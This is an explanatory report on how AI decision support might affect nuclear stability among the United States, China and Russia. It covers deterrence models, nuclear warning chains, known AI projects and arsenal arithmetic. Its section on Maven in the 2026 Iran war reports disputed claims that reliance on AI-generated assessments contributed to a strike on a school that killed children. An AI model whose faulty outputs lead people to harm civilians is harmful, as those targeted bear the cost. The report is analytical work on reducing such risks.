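# AI Decision Support and Nuclear Stability among the United States, China and Russia

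## What does stability mean among nuclear powers, and what is AI decision support?

For most of the nuclear age, the United States and the Soviet Union held nearly all of the world's nuclear weapons, and the theory of how nuclear rivals avoid war developed around them. China's build-up is turning this bipolar relationship into a tripolar one, in which each of the three powers must deter the other two. All three governments also want to lead in military artificial intelligence (AI). McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the US State Department, judged that all three would probably look for nuclear uses for AI. Whether AI makes a three-way rivalry less stable than a two-way one depends first on what "stable" means.

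### Deterrence and two kinds of stability

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack by threatening harm that would outweigh anything the opponent could gain. Among nuclear powers, the threat depends on a second-strike force, the weapons a country could still deliver after absorbing a nuclear attack. A country with a hundred warheads on submarines that nobody can find has a strong second-strike force, while one with a thousand warheads at three airfields may have almost none, because a few accurate missiles could destroy them all.

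First-strike stability is a condition in which no nuclear power, even in a crisis, sees an advantage in attacking first. The idea owes most to the economist Thomas Schelling, who described in 1960 how a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" could push two countries into a war that neither wanted. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, turned the idea into a comparison between what a country would suffer if it struck first and what it might suffer if it waited and the enemy struck.

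In a simplified version of that comparison, let F be the damage a country expects if it strikes first and then takes the retaliation, S the damage if the enemy strikes it first, and p the leader's estimate of the chance that the enemy is about to strike. The expected damage from waiting is p × S, so striking first looks less damaging only when p is greater than F/S. Against a strong second-strike force, F is almost as large as S, and a leader would have to be nearly certain of an attack before striking first made sense. If a first strike could cut F to a fifth of S, an estimate of just over 20 per cent would be enough. Real leaders weigh much else, but the model usefully separates weapons and their basing, which determine F and S, from warning systems and the people who read them, which determine p.

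Kent and his co-authors also found that smaller arsenals are not always safer, because the type and basing of weapons matter more than the number. If two countries each have 50 missiles in fixed silos, with ten warheads per missile, either can aim two warheads at every opposing silo by firing just ten missiles. Whoever fires first might disarm the other and keep 40 missiles in reserve. With one warhead per missile, the same attack would need 100 missiles, and each country has only 50. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) noted in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study Congress required, that the United States has converted its land-based missiles to single warheads, which makes them less tempting targets.

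Arms-race stability concerns years rather than minutes. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) defines it as the absence of any incentive to enlarge or improve a nuclear force out of fear that an opponent would gain by striking first in some future crisis. Two countries can have one kind of stability without the other. Suppose each keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines that the other cannot find, so neither would gain by firing first. Then one begins research that might make submarines detectable in ten years. The other orders more submarines and some mobile missiles as insurance, its rival sees the order as aggression, and both build more weapons. The two countries are now in an arms race, although they still have first-strike stability.

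Acton treats crisis stability and arms race stability as the same phenomenon on different timescales. A government that fears a first strike can launch weapons within minutes, raise its alert level within hours or days, move existing weapons within months, or build new ones over years. Both kinds of stability are usually grouped under the term strategic stability, which Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability* defines in terms that assume only two sides: neither has an incentive to strike first in a crisis or to expand its arsenal.

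Critics have objected for decades that countries go to war over politics, regardless of how their missiles are based. Acton accepts this but argues that once a political crisis has made nuclear use a real possibility, no one should have an added reason to strike out of fear that someone else will strike first. He uses "first-strike stability" for the effects of hardware alone and "crisis stability" when emotion, bad advice and misperception are also included. The broader term is more useful for judging AI because the software would change advice and perception, and leaders act on the advantage they perceive, whether or not it exists.

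### From launch to order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, links, people and procedures that carry warnings up to a leader and orders down to the forces. Outsiders know the American system best. Knight-Boyle (2025) traced it step by step in *All the King's Weapons* for the Federation of American Scientists. Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a large rocket engine almost as soon as it lights. Ground stations process the data and send the result to three command centres: NORAD, the US-Canadian warning command, in Colorado; Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the US nuclear forces, in Nebraska; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

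Officers then have to interpret what the satellites have seen. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examined a 2011 STRATCOM manual that divides this task into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a launch from background such as the aurora and solar glare. Discrimination means calculating from the launch's direction and location whether it threatens anyone who matters to the United States, and notification means telling the command centres. According to the manual, operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but can never reduce it to zero.

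Within minutes, the warning teams tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way. If their confidence is high enough, a conference begins among specialists and expands to include senior officers, the defence secretary and finally the president. If a massive surprise attack appeared to be under way, the officers in charge would probably bring in the president at once. About ten minutes after launch, ground radars with a range of some 3,000 miles could start to track the missiles in mid-flight and estimate where they will land. The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on prepared strike options. Only the president may order nuclear use, and he needs nobody's consent. If he chooses an option, he proves his identity with a code, and the Pentagon centre sends the order to the launch crews.

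A US president would have little time to decide how to respond to a nuclear attack. Blair (2018), a former missile launch officer, writes in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that a missile from the far side of the planet reaches US territory in about 30 minutes, and one from a forward submarine in about 15. The president's briefing may shrink to 30 seconds, he writes, and the time to deliberate and decide to six minutes or less. After the order, as many as 400 land-based missiles could leave their silos in under five minutes, while submarines would take about 15. Nobody can reverse the order, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) notes, citing Blair. Subtracting five minutes for the silo launch from each flight time leaves about 25 minutes for detection, assessment, conference and decision if the attack comes from land, and about ten if it comes from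 a nearby submarine.

Chambers and colleagues dispute the view that time pressure would push a president to launch. In their account, the president and advisers move back and forth between assessing the situation and weighing responses, and a nuclear strike is never the default. They add that a deadline of minutes would matter much only in an apparent massive strike on the silos, which they consider extremely unlikely. Blair replies that in exercises officers still push the president to authorise retaliation quickly, a habit known as "jamming". The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because even if a real attack of that size is very improbable, the worst kind of false alarm (a warning of an attack that is not happening) would look like one.

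### Launch on warning and the second sensor

Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before the attacking warheads land. According to the National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified records, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined "launch under attack" the same way during the Cold War. The option exists mainly because of missiles in silos. The enemy knows where they are, and they can leave only by being fired, whereas submarines can hide and bombers can take off and later turn back.

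Harold Brown, later defence secretary, saw an advantage in launching missiles on warning of an attack. He argued in 1970 that an enemy would find it "relatively risky and unattractive" to aim at silos that might be empty by the time his warheads arrived. Other officials thought the drawbacks outweighed this advantage. Paul Nitze, a veteran of several administrations, called the practice "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. In 1979 William Odom of the White House staff argued that the warning sensors were not good enough, and that the American missiles would in any case hit Soviet silos that were already empty.

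Analysts still disagree about whether to keep the option of launching missiles before an incoming attack lands. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2019) warned that a rushed president might fail to answer a real attack or might answer a false one, and proposed that presidents be able to order a delayed response instead. Chambers and colleagues would keep the prompt option because it complicates an attacker's plans, though they add that US policy is not to rely on it. If a country keeps the option and its silo missiles can survive only by launching in time, part of its retaliatory power depends on the quality of its information.

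This is why warning officers look for confirmation from two physically different kinds of sensor, a rule Americans call dual phenomenology. An infrared satellite detects the heat of a burning engine, while a radar detects radio waves that bounce off the missile itself. Sunlight glaring off a cloud may look like an engine in the satellite's data but returns no radar echo, and orbiting debris may look like a missile on radar but gives off no engine heat. If each kind of sensor wrongly reported an attack on one day in a thousand, and the errors were independent, both would do so on the same day about once in 2,700 years.

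Those figures are invented, and multiplying them is valid only if the errors are independent. A fault in a computer that handles both data streams could produce both "confirmations" at once. Confirmation also takes time, and Knight-Boyle notes that a president under severe pressure might order a launch before the radars have reported. People also check the warning. Analysts ask whether an attack makes sense in the current international situation, and the conference brings in other sources. Standards vary even within one military. Hayes found that commanders facing short-range missiles in a regional war accept more false reports in exchange for faster warning, although their warnings come from the same satellites as the president's.

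### Where AI decision support sits on the chain

AI decision support is software that detects, classifies, predicts or recommends for human decision-makers but does not itself order a launch. Militaries could use it at five points in the warning chain, several of which Agahi (2026) describes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. In detection, it can search sensor data for launches and spot odd readings that point to a broken sensor. In classification, it can use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile, or compare its heat signature with those of earlier launches. In fusion, it can combine satellite, radar and intelligence data into one picture, including links that a tired analyst might miss.

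Forecasting an opponent's intentions is harder than detecting a launch. Rocket engines obey physics and software can learn from every test launch, but no government has a record of past decisions to start a nuclear war between major powers. Agahi therefore thinks AI may be good at finding launches and still lack the political and military context to tell whether one is a threat. Finally, AI could help draft options. STRATCOM planners can already build a small new strike plan during a crisis, but Knight-Boyle reports that a large one, with its legal review, would take longer than a crisis allows. Software that drafted plans faster would give the president more options, but it might also make a hasty choice look well prepared.

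The same tool could therefore strengthen or weaken stability. McDonnell and colleagues list shorter decision time among the risks of AI and longer decision time among the benefits, and they put analysis, planning and decision support among the uses whose effect depends on the details. If software recognises a launch two minutes sooner, the president may gain two minutes to think, or his staff may expect an answer two minutes earlier. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, adds that a recommendation whose reasoning nobody can inspect may bias a leader towards acting.

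Delegated launch authority, a separate matter, is the power to order a launch without going back to the national leader. Blair records that US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave some military commanders this power in advance. A government could in principle also give it to a machine, and most public promises concern that step. According to SIPRI (2025), just over half of the nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that humans will keep control of decisions on nuclear use. SIPRI's later study, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found no agreement on what human control means.

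A president might have six minutes to decide, one screen, a machine estimate that the attack is 97 per cent certain and three machine-drafted responses. He would still hold full launch authority, but software would have shaped nearly everything he knew. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, worries most about AI in intelligence and conventional systems outside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), because leaders may not realise that it has influenced the reports they read.

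### Two powers or three, with AI or without

A third nuclear power and AI decision support can each change stability without the other, so a fair test needs four situations.

| | Without AI decision support | With AI decision support |
|---|---|---|
| **Two powers** | Each watches one rival, and people interpret the sensors with ordinary software. | Each still watches one rival, but AI helps to interpret warnings and draft responses. |
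| **Three powers** | Each watches two rivals, sizes its forces against both, and may have to ask which one has fired. | Each watches two rivals through AI, and its rivals may be doing the same. |

Comparing the first cell with the last, the Cold War with the near future, would show whether danger had grown but not why. Say that the risk of nuclear war in a crisis stands at 10 on some scale for two powers without AI, at 14 for two powers with AI, and at 15 for three powers without it. AI has then added 4 and the third power 5. If the two simply add up, three powers with AI should stand at 19. A result of 25 would mean that 6 points come only from the combination, while a result of 16 would mean that AI does less harm among three powers than between two. Written out, the joint effect is

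(three powers with AI − three powers without AI) − (two powers with AI − two powers without AI).

The first bracket is the harm AI does among three powers, and the second is the harm it does between two. An answer needs both, and so all four cells. For example, an experiment in which officers trust a faulty machine supports a worry about AI, but the same officers might trust it just as much with only one rival to watch. An argument that three countries cannot all feel secure with the same number of warheads concerns the third power, and would hold without AI. Software that blames a launch on the wrong country is a better candidate for a joint effect, since that mistake needs a second suspect as well as a machine. But human analysts could make the same mistake unaided, so only the errors the software adds count. There is no clean historical example of three equal nuclear powers, with or without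 AI, so the evidence for the lower row has to come largely from models, war games and experiments.

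## Where do the United States, China and Russia use AI in nuclear warning and analysis?

The United States and Russia have used computers in nuclear warning since the Cold War, so whether they "use AI" depends on what counts as AI. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023), a study for the European Leadership Network, distinguishes older rule-based software from deep learning. Rule-based software follows instructions that engineers wrote in advance, such as to report any moving heat source above a set brightness. It works well when the inputs are predictable, and the nuclear powers already have it in their command systems. Deep learning, the method behind chatbots and modern image recognition, adjusts a vast number of internal values until the software's output fits its training examples. It can handle far more varied data, but even its developers often cannot explain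 a particular result.

Today's arguments are mostly about deep learning, and there is more public evidence about its use in the United States than in China or Russia. Saltini found a growing literature on American plans but little public information about the other nuclear powers. American commanders testify before Congress and the Pentagon publicizes many of its projects, while Chinese and Russian officials disclose much less. A longer list of American projects therefore does not prove that the United States is ahead.

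### The United States

*On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces automation in American warning systems to the 1950s, when the SAGE air-defence network used large computers to process radar data and guide interceptors. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System later filtered cluttered radar echoes automatically. By the 1970s, software was detecting the infrared signature of missile plumes in data from warning satellites. Agahi notes that the present system is still semi-automated, with software detecting and tracking possible launches and people interpreting them.

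The Department of Defense is now replacing much of its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that American NC3 has 250 ground, space and airborne systems, and Shanahan puts the Air Force's share at more than 100. Hays writes that many components began as analogue technology and are only now becoming digital. Digital equipment makes it easier to add machine learning, but it also gives hackers more to attack.

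In *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton*, Cotton (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that STRATCOM, which he then led, would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". The clearest nuclear use in his testimony is defending NC3 networks, where STRATCOM wants AI to help spot intruders. STRATCOM also leads a pilot project, which Congress ordered, to monitor those networks more closely. Cotton was vaguer about other uses. He saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", which suggests that most of the adoption was still to come.

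His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has described wider ambitions for AI. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Correll told an intelligence conference that AI could flag signs of change long before a human analyst, giving leaders more warning, and could quickly model missions for them. He said that AI would not replace people in key decisions and admitted that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in deploying new technology. GovCIO Media's account of the speech mentions no AI system already used in nuclear warning. In Salem's *STRATCOM*, a trade-press report on the command's 2026 Deterrence Symposium, Correll lists AI and autonomous systems as one part of a modernisation that also covers missiles, submarines, bombers and NC3.

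These statements seem to contradict Shanahan, who wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Part of the disagreement is about what it means to put AI into NC3. Software that guards a network against hackers is inside NC3, but it does not judge whether missiles are coming. Hays more usefully singled out the "critical decision nodes" of NC3, writing in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into them. These nodes would include the points where people assess an attack or order a response.

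Scharre and Depp reached a similar judgement in June in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026). They wrote that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Their assessment is about priorities and does not rule out smaller or secret projects. They name NC3 cybersecurity as an area where work continues.

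Missile-warning software is more closely tied to the nuclear mission. Agahi reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce the number of false missile tracks. Hays reports that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with using AI to tell missile trajectories apart in cluttered surroundings. Neither account shows that such software is in use for nuclear warning.

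The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants software that merges radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified reports into one continuously updated account of space and missile threats. Its call for proposals, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, has a deadline of 24 September 2026. New data should reach the user within five seconds, and ideally within two. The software should attach a confidence score to its output, record where the data came from and assign events to "specific threat actors", which is harder when there is more than one nuclear rival. Its alerts could go to an analyst for checking, to a person who only supervises, or straight into an automated process. The Pentagon does not already have this software, and the call does not mention nuclear warning.

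The best-documented link between conventional AI and the nuclear system is Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All Domain Command and Control Strategy* (2022) divides the work into "sense", "make sense" and "act", and makes integration with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) one of five lines of effort. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) places AI mainly in the "make sense" part, where software would sort and analyse incoming information for commanders.

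It is hard to tell how far the integration has gone. Fujimoto and Benz note that in 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, was still urging the Pentagon to develop a framework for measuring progress on the network. Hays writes that the Air Force's related programme, the Advanced Battle Management System, has not formally become part of nuclear operations.

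Some outsiders infer more than officials have announced. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, published three days before Scharre and Depp's assessment, draws on contracts, government documents and commanders' remarks. It argues that the AI the United States used against Iran is now entering "left of launch" work, which means predicting a missile launch and preventing it through cyberattack, sabotage or a strike on the launcher. Both accounts could be right, because software that looks for launch preparations may belong to an intelligence agency or a conventional command. But contracts seldom show whose decisions the software's results inform, so they are weaker evidence than a commander's testimony.

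### China

China's public statements mostly concern military AI in general. Its 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Saltini describes the Chinese idea of "intelligentised" warfare as the use of AI at every level of war. The Pentagon's 2022 report on the Chinese military describes a related concept, multi-domain precision warfare, which has a similar purpose to JADC2. A network using big data and AI would find weak points in American forces and direct strikes against them.

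In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University examined public records of 343 Chinese military AI contracts from 2020. The purchases included AI for autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis, maintenance and electronic warfare. Public records leave out secret purchases, which would very likely include any software for nuclear warning.

With some Russian help, China is expanding its warning system, which includes large ground radars and infrared satellites. According to the Pentagon's 2025 report, the satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre in three or four minutes. That speed requires automation but not deep learning, since American satellites had automated detection half a century ago.

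Outsiders do not know whether China also uses deep learning to interpret warnings. Saltini, who drew on confidential meetings of experts from the five long-established nuclear powers, concludes that all five governments see value in AI for early threat detection and decision support. This is evidence that they are interested in AI, but not much evidence that they have deployed it. China agreed with the United States in November 2024 that people should control nuclear weapons, but that does not rule out using software to analyse warnings while a person makes the decision.

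### Russia

Russian leaders also speak of AI in broad terms. President Vladimir Putin told students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and Saltini finds that Russia associates progress in AI with its global standing and sovereignty. Russia operates early-warning radars and infrared satellites. Its National Defence Management Centre in Moscow, which dates from 2014, houses the control centres for nuclear forces, combat operations and daily military business. There is no reliable public account of how much deep learning, if any, these systems contain.

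Perimeter, which Western writers often call "Dead Hand", is the Russian system that comes up most often in debates about nuclear automation. The Soviet Union put it on duty in 1985 to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), the leadership would activate the system in a crisis. Sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for light, shock waves and radiation from nuclear explosions, while other equipment checked whether the links to the General Staff still worked. If the sensors detected explosions and the links were dead, the authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers also considered a fully automatic version, but the government did not adopt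 it.

Perimeter relies on fixed rules and leaves the last step to people, so it is closer to delegated launch authority than to AI decision support. It may also have been stabilising in one respect. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, argued that leaders who trusted it would feel less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning, because retaliation would follow even if they waited and died. But if sensors gave false readings during a communications failure, launch authority could pass to officers who had no way of asking Moscow what had happened.

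In 2011 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, confirmed that Perimeter was still on duty. No solid public evidence supports claims that Russia has since added modern AI to it.

SIPRI notes that Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly operate autonomously once Russia deploys it. Because Poseidon is a delivery vehicle, its autonomy would help carry the weapon to its target rather than help people decide whether to use it.

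The lack of information may itself cause trouble, because each of the three powers has to guess whether its two rivals are putting AI into their nuclear command. Shanahan argues that the mere perception that a state is doing so could be destabilising. If American planners wrongly concluded that China had automated its warning analysis, they might hurry to do the same, and Russia would then have new reasons to worry about both countries.

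### How conventional AI reaches a nuclear decision

AI can affect a nuclear decision without being part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). American early-warning satellites detect both conventional and nuclear attacks, and SIPRI notes that they can also trigger missile defences. Suppose that, during a regional war, engineers adjust the software that analyses the satellite data to report fainter launches of short-range missiles. Regional commanders are willing to accept the extra false reports this causes, but if the same software serves the centres that warn the president, those centres will receive them too.

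Shared networks can spread an error from one AI program to others. One program might label a lorry as a missile launcher, a second might include it in an estimate of how many launchers have left their base, and a third might summarise the estimate for a commander. An officer who sees the same claim on three displays may take it for three separate confirmations, although it comes from one mistake. Shanahan calls these chains cascading effects and warns that minor errors could have disproportionate consequences once militaries link many AI models together.

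A country can also misread an attack on a system that its conventional and nuclear forces share. SIPRI gives the example of an AI-assisted cyberattack on a shared space system. The attacker may want only to hinder conventional operations, but the victim could respond as if the attacker were disabling its nuclear deterrent.

Intelligence analysis can shape a leader's expectations days before any alert. Suppose a president's advisers put the chance that a rival is about to strike at 1 per cent. Satellites then show missile units leaving their bases, which is 20 times as likely before an attack as at other times. The advisers should raise their estimate to about 17 per cent. If an earlier AI-assisted report had persuaded them to start from 10 per cent, the same images should lead them to raise it to about 69 per cent.

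In the simplified model of first-strike stability, a leader who could cut the expected damage to a fifth by striking first would wait if the estimated chance of an enemy attack were 17 per cent, and strike if it were 69 per cent. These figures are invented. The warning data and the software that processes them are the same in both cases, and only the earlier report is different.

Shanahan is particularly concerned about language models here. An officer with no nuclear duties might use one to summarise reports, and the summary might later be used in nuclear planning without any indication that AI had produced it. He would require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

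### Maven in the Iran war

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to speed up the analysis of surveillance data, and Shanahan was its first director. The software company Palantir now supplies the Maven system, which helps military staff find objects in imagery, combine intelligence about them and designate them as targets. Shanahan says Maven's image-recognition software is one of the seemingly unrelated tools that could amplify other influences on a nuclear decision.

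The United States and Israel began the war against Iran on 28 February 2026, and Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning. Agahi adds that it made targeting much faster. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek report of November 2026, credits Maven with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. Many people can work on targets at once, so each check could have taken longer than 86 seconds, but checking targets at that pace requires a very large staff or a great deal of work in advance.

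On the first day of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Agahi reports that it killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, and presents it as a result of relying on AI-generated assessments without properly verifying the underlying intelligence.

Others dispute the part AI played. US officials quoted in the press have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). At the time, Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played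 in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June).

The competing explanations involve different failures. If the military's records were out of date, a careful analyst working without AI might have chosen the same building, and the software may only have made the strike happen sooner. If the software misread current data, the error began there. If officers received warnings and went ahead anyway, their procedures failed, perhaps partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders cannot tell how much each failure contributed, and the strike does not prove that AI selected a school.

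A similar mistake could have nuclear consequences in a war between nuclear powers. Iran has no nuclear weapons, but Russia's Iskander launchers can fire both nuclear and conventional missiles, according to SIPRI. If an old record listed an Iskander unit as purely conventional, a fast targeting system might help American forces destroy nuclear weapons unintentionally. Russian leaders would then have to judge whether the United States had begun to destroy Russia's nuclear arsenal. This could happen whether the United States faced one nuclear rival or two, so the risk comes primarily from AI rather than from the number of rivals.

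The table sets out the known and suspected uses, along with older automated systems that often come up in the same debate.

| Function | Country | Status | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated detection and tracking of launches | United States | In service for decades | Strong: official descriptions and technical histories |
| AI to protect NC3 networks from intruders | United States | Work under way, including a related monitoring pilot | Strong on intent, from testimony; little on results |
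| Machine learning to reduce false missile tracks | United States | In development in 2024 | Moderate; no public sign of use in nuclear warning |
| AI to merge data on space and missile threats | United States | Call for proposals, September 2026 | Strong that the plan exists; no results yet |
| Link between NC3 and the joint command network | United States | Official goal since 2022 | Strong for the goal; weak on progress |
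| AI to predict and prevent missile launches | United States | Outside inference | Limited: contracts, documents and commanders' remarks |
| AI for intelligence analysis and targeting, including Maven | United States | In service in the 2026 Iran war | Strong for its use; disputed for its role at Minab |
| Missile-warning radars and satellites | China | In service and growing; AI content unknown | Moderate for the system, largely from US assessments; very weak for AI |
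| AI for conventional command and analysis | China | Military concept, with some purchases | Moderate: official writings, US assessments and contract records |
| Missile-warning radars and satellites | Russia | In service; AI content unknown | Strong for the system; very weak for AI |
| Perimeter | Russia | On duty in 2011, according to its commander; fixed rules with people at the last step | Moderate for the design; no solid evidence of modern AI |
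| Autonomous operation of the Poseidon drone | Russia | In development | Moderate for the weapon; limited on how its autonomy works |

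## Can three nuclear powers all keep forces that survive a first strike?

The simplest argument against a stable three-way balance is about the size of arsenals and doesn't depend on AI. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted a nuclear arsenal about as large as the other's. According to Hudson Institute's *The New Nuclear Age*, this parity was one of two features of the two-power system, along with mutually assured destruction, in which each country could destroy the other even after absorbing an attack. Three countries cannot all have parity if each insists on matching the other two combined.

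### Matching two rivals at once

Let U, R and C stand for the number of weapons that the United States, Russia and China have. If each country wants at least as many as its two rivals together, three conditions must hold:

U ≥ R + C

R ≥ U + C

C ≥ U + R

The left sides add up to the total of all three arsenals, U + R + C, and the right sides add up to twice that total, because each arsenal appears there twice. The total must therefore be at least twice itself. Since no country can have fewer than zero weapons, this is possible only if all three have none.

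Suppose the three countries start with 1,000 weapons each and the United States builds up to 2,000. Russia then needs 3,000 to match the United States and China combined, and China needs 5,000 to match the United States and Russia. The United States now faces 8,000 weapons and has to quadruple its arsenal. The problem remains even if only the United States and Russia insist on matching the other two countries combined. Adding their two conditions gives 0 ≥ 2C, where C is the number of Chinese weapons, so both can succeed only if China has none.

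Claudio Cioffi-Revilla, a computational social scientist, goes further in *Deterrence Among Three to Twelve Nuclear Powers* (2024). He argues that no levels of armaments can support stable deterrence among three or more adversaries unless they form two alliances, in which case they behave like two powers. The algebra of parity is consistent with this exception. If Russia and China pooled 1,000 weapons each, the United States could match them with 2,000.

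Whether the wider claim holds depends on what "stable" means. Cioffi-Revilla also regards two-power deterrence as fundamentally unstable, and writes that second-strike forces reduce the instability. The same remedy could work for three powers. Suppose each country has 250 warheads on submarines that nobody can find, and 80 per cent of those warheads would reach their targets. After any attack, each country could still deliver 200 warheads, 100 on each rival. Even if one country built another thousand warheads, it could not disarm the other two. Some armament levels therefore give all three a second-strike force, as long as the submarines stay hidden.

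### Surviving weapons instead of parity

When STRATCOM asked whether deterrence theory changes with three powers of similar strength, the research firm NSI (2021) answered that it does not. To deter each rival, a government needs enough weapons that would survive an attack, however many the rivals have. But a third power may still raise the number, and AI may raise it again:

weapons needed = warheads to deliver ÷ (share that work × share that survive)

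Suppose a country wants to be able to deliver 100 warheads on each rival, and that 25 per cent of its weapons would survive a first strike and 80 per cent of the survivors would work. It needs 100 ÷ (0.8 × 0.25), or 500, weapons against one rival and 1,000 against two. Now suppose AI helps an attacker track mobile launchers, and the share that survive falls to 10 per cent.

| Share of weapons that survive | Needed against one rival | Needed against two rivals | Difference |
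|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 10 per cent | 1,250 | 2,500 | 1,250 |

These figures are illustrative, and no government has published such a calculation. In the table, a second rival doubles the requirement with or without AI, but the number of extra weapons grows from 500 without AI to 1,250 with it. AI adds 750 weapons to the requirement against one rival and 1,500 against two, so by the test of a joint effect, 750 weapons come only from the combination of AI and a second rival. The ratio is unchanged, but the difference matters more for an arms race because governments have to build and fund each extra weapon, and rival intelligence agencies count them.

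The doubling assumes that the United States must deter both rivals at once with separate sets of weapons. But it can often aim a surviving missile at whichever country attacked. If China alone is considering a strike on the United States, 100 deliverable American warheads threaten China with the same damage whether or not Russia exists. On this view, the same 500 weapons are enough to deter either rival. The United States would need more only if it expected both to attack together, or if it feared that retaliating against one would leave it with nothing to deter the other. A government that wanted 100 deliverable warheads for the attacker and 50 in reserve for the other rival would need 750 weapons, halfway between 500 and 1,000.

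The figure of 100 delivered warheads is also disputable. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a study of autonomous systems and AI, even a low probability that a single weapon would survive might be enough to deter a first strike. If ten delivered warheads would deter each rival, every number in the table falls by 90%, and the largest requirement is 250. Planners who want to destroy an enemy's remaining missiles as well as threaten its cities will need many more warheads. The US debate over force size is partly about which of these tasks the weapons are for.

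A third power can also reduce the share of a country's forces that would survive a first strike. In the earlier example of two countries with 50 single-warhead missiles each in silos, neither has the 100 warheads it would need to disarm the other. If a third country also has 50 missiles, two of the three acting together have exactly the 100 they need. But the attack would empty their own silos, and each would have to trust the other not to have kept a few missiles back. If a quarter of a country's force survives because it is on submarines that neither attacker can find, the second attacker does not reduce that share.

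### The cost of striking first and the cost of waiting

The arithmetic above gives the size of a force but not how tempting it would be to attack it. To measure the temptation, later analysts built an index on the comparison that Kent and colleagues had made at RAND, a US research organisation. Canavan (2001), in *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, a paper from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gives the usual form:

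index = (C₁ ÷ C₂) × (C₁′ ÷ C₂′)

C₁ is one country's cost if it strikes first and then suffers retaliation, and C₂ is its cost if the enemy strikes first. The marked terms are the same costs for the other country. An index of 1 means neither country gains by striking first, and an index closer to zero means a stronger temptation to do so. In one of Canavan's examples, two equal countries each have 500 vulnerable missiles and 250 survivable ones. With three warheads on each vulnerable missile, the index is about 0.4. With five, the cost on his scale is 0.33 for striking first and 0.74 for being struck first, so the index is about 0.2.

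Canavan nevertheless thinks the index measures the wrong choice. A leader deciding whether to attack compares attacking with doing nothing, because nobody plans to strike second. Canavan counts harm left undone to the enemy as a loss, and he sets the loss from doing nothing at 0.38. A country certain of striking first would therefore attack, because its loss would be only 0.33. If it had only an even chance of striking first, its expected loss would be about 0.54, and it would do better not to attack. In this example, neither side would choose to attack as long as each has at least a 12 per cent chance of striking second.

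The result is sensitive to how much each leader wants to hurt the other. When Canavan halved that preference for both countries in his calculations for later US and Russian forces, the incentive to strike disappeared, regardless of how likely either was to strike first. Because satellites cannot measure this preference, the index is better for comparing two force designs under the same assumptions than for estimating the chance of war.

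Canavan also modelled three countries, in which one strong country has to divide its forces between a strong rival and a weaker one. The weaker country hardly disturbs the balance between the strong ones. But a strong country could disarm the weaker one with a small part of its arsenal, which gives the weaker country a reason to fire early. Canavan found that these incentives were worst when the weaker country's arsenal was very small, and that they offset each other at intermediate sizes. By this logic, some growth in a small Chinese arsenal could have made a first strike less likely. The model leaves out war between the first country's two rivals, so it does not show whether China's growth would make Russia feel less secure.

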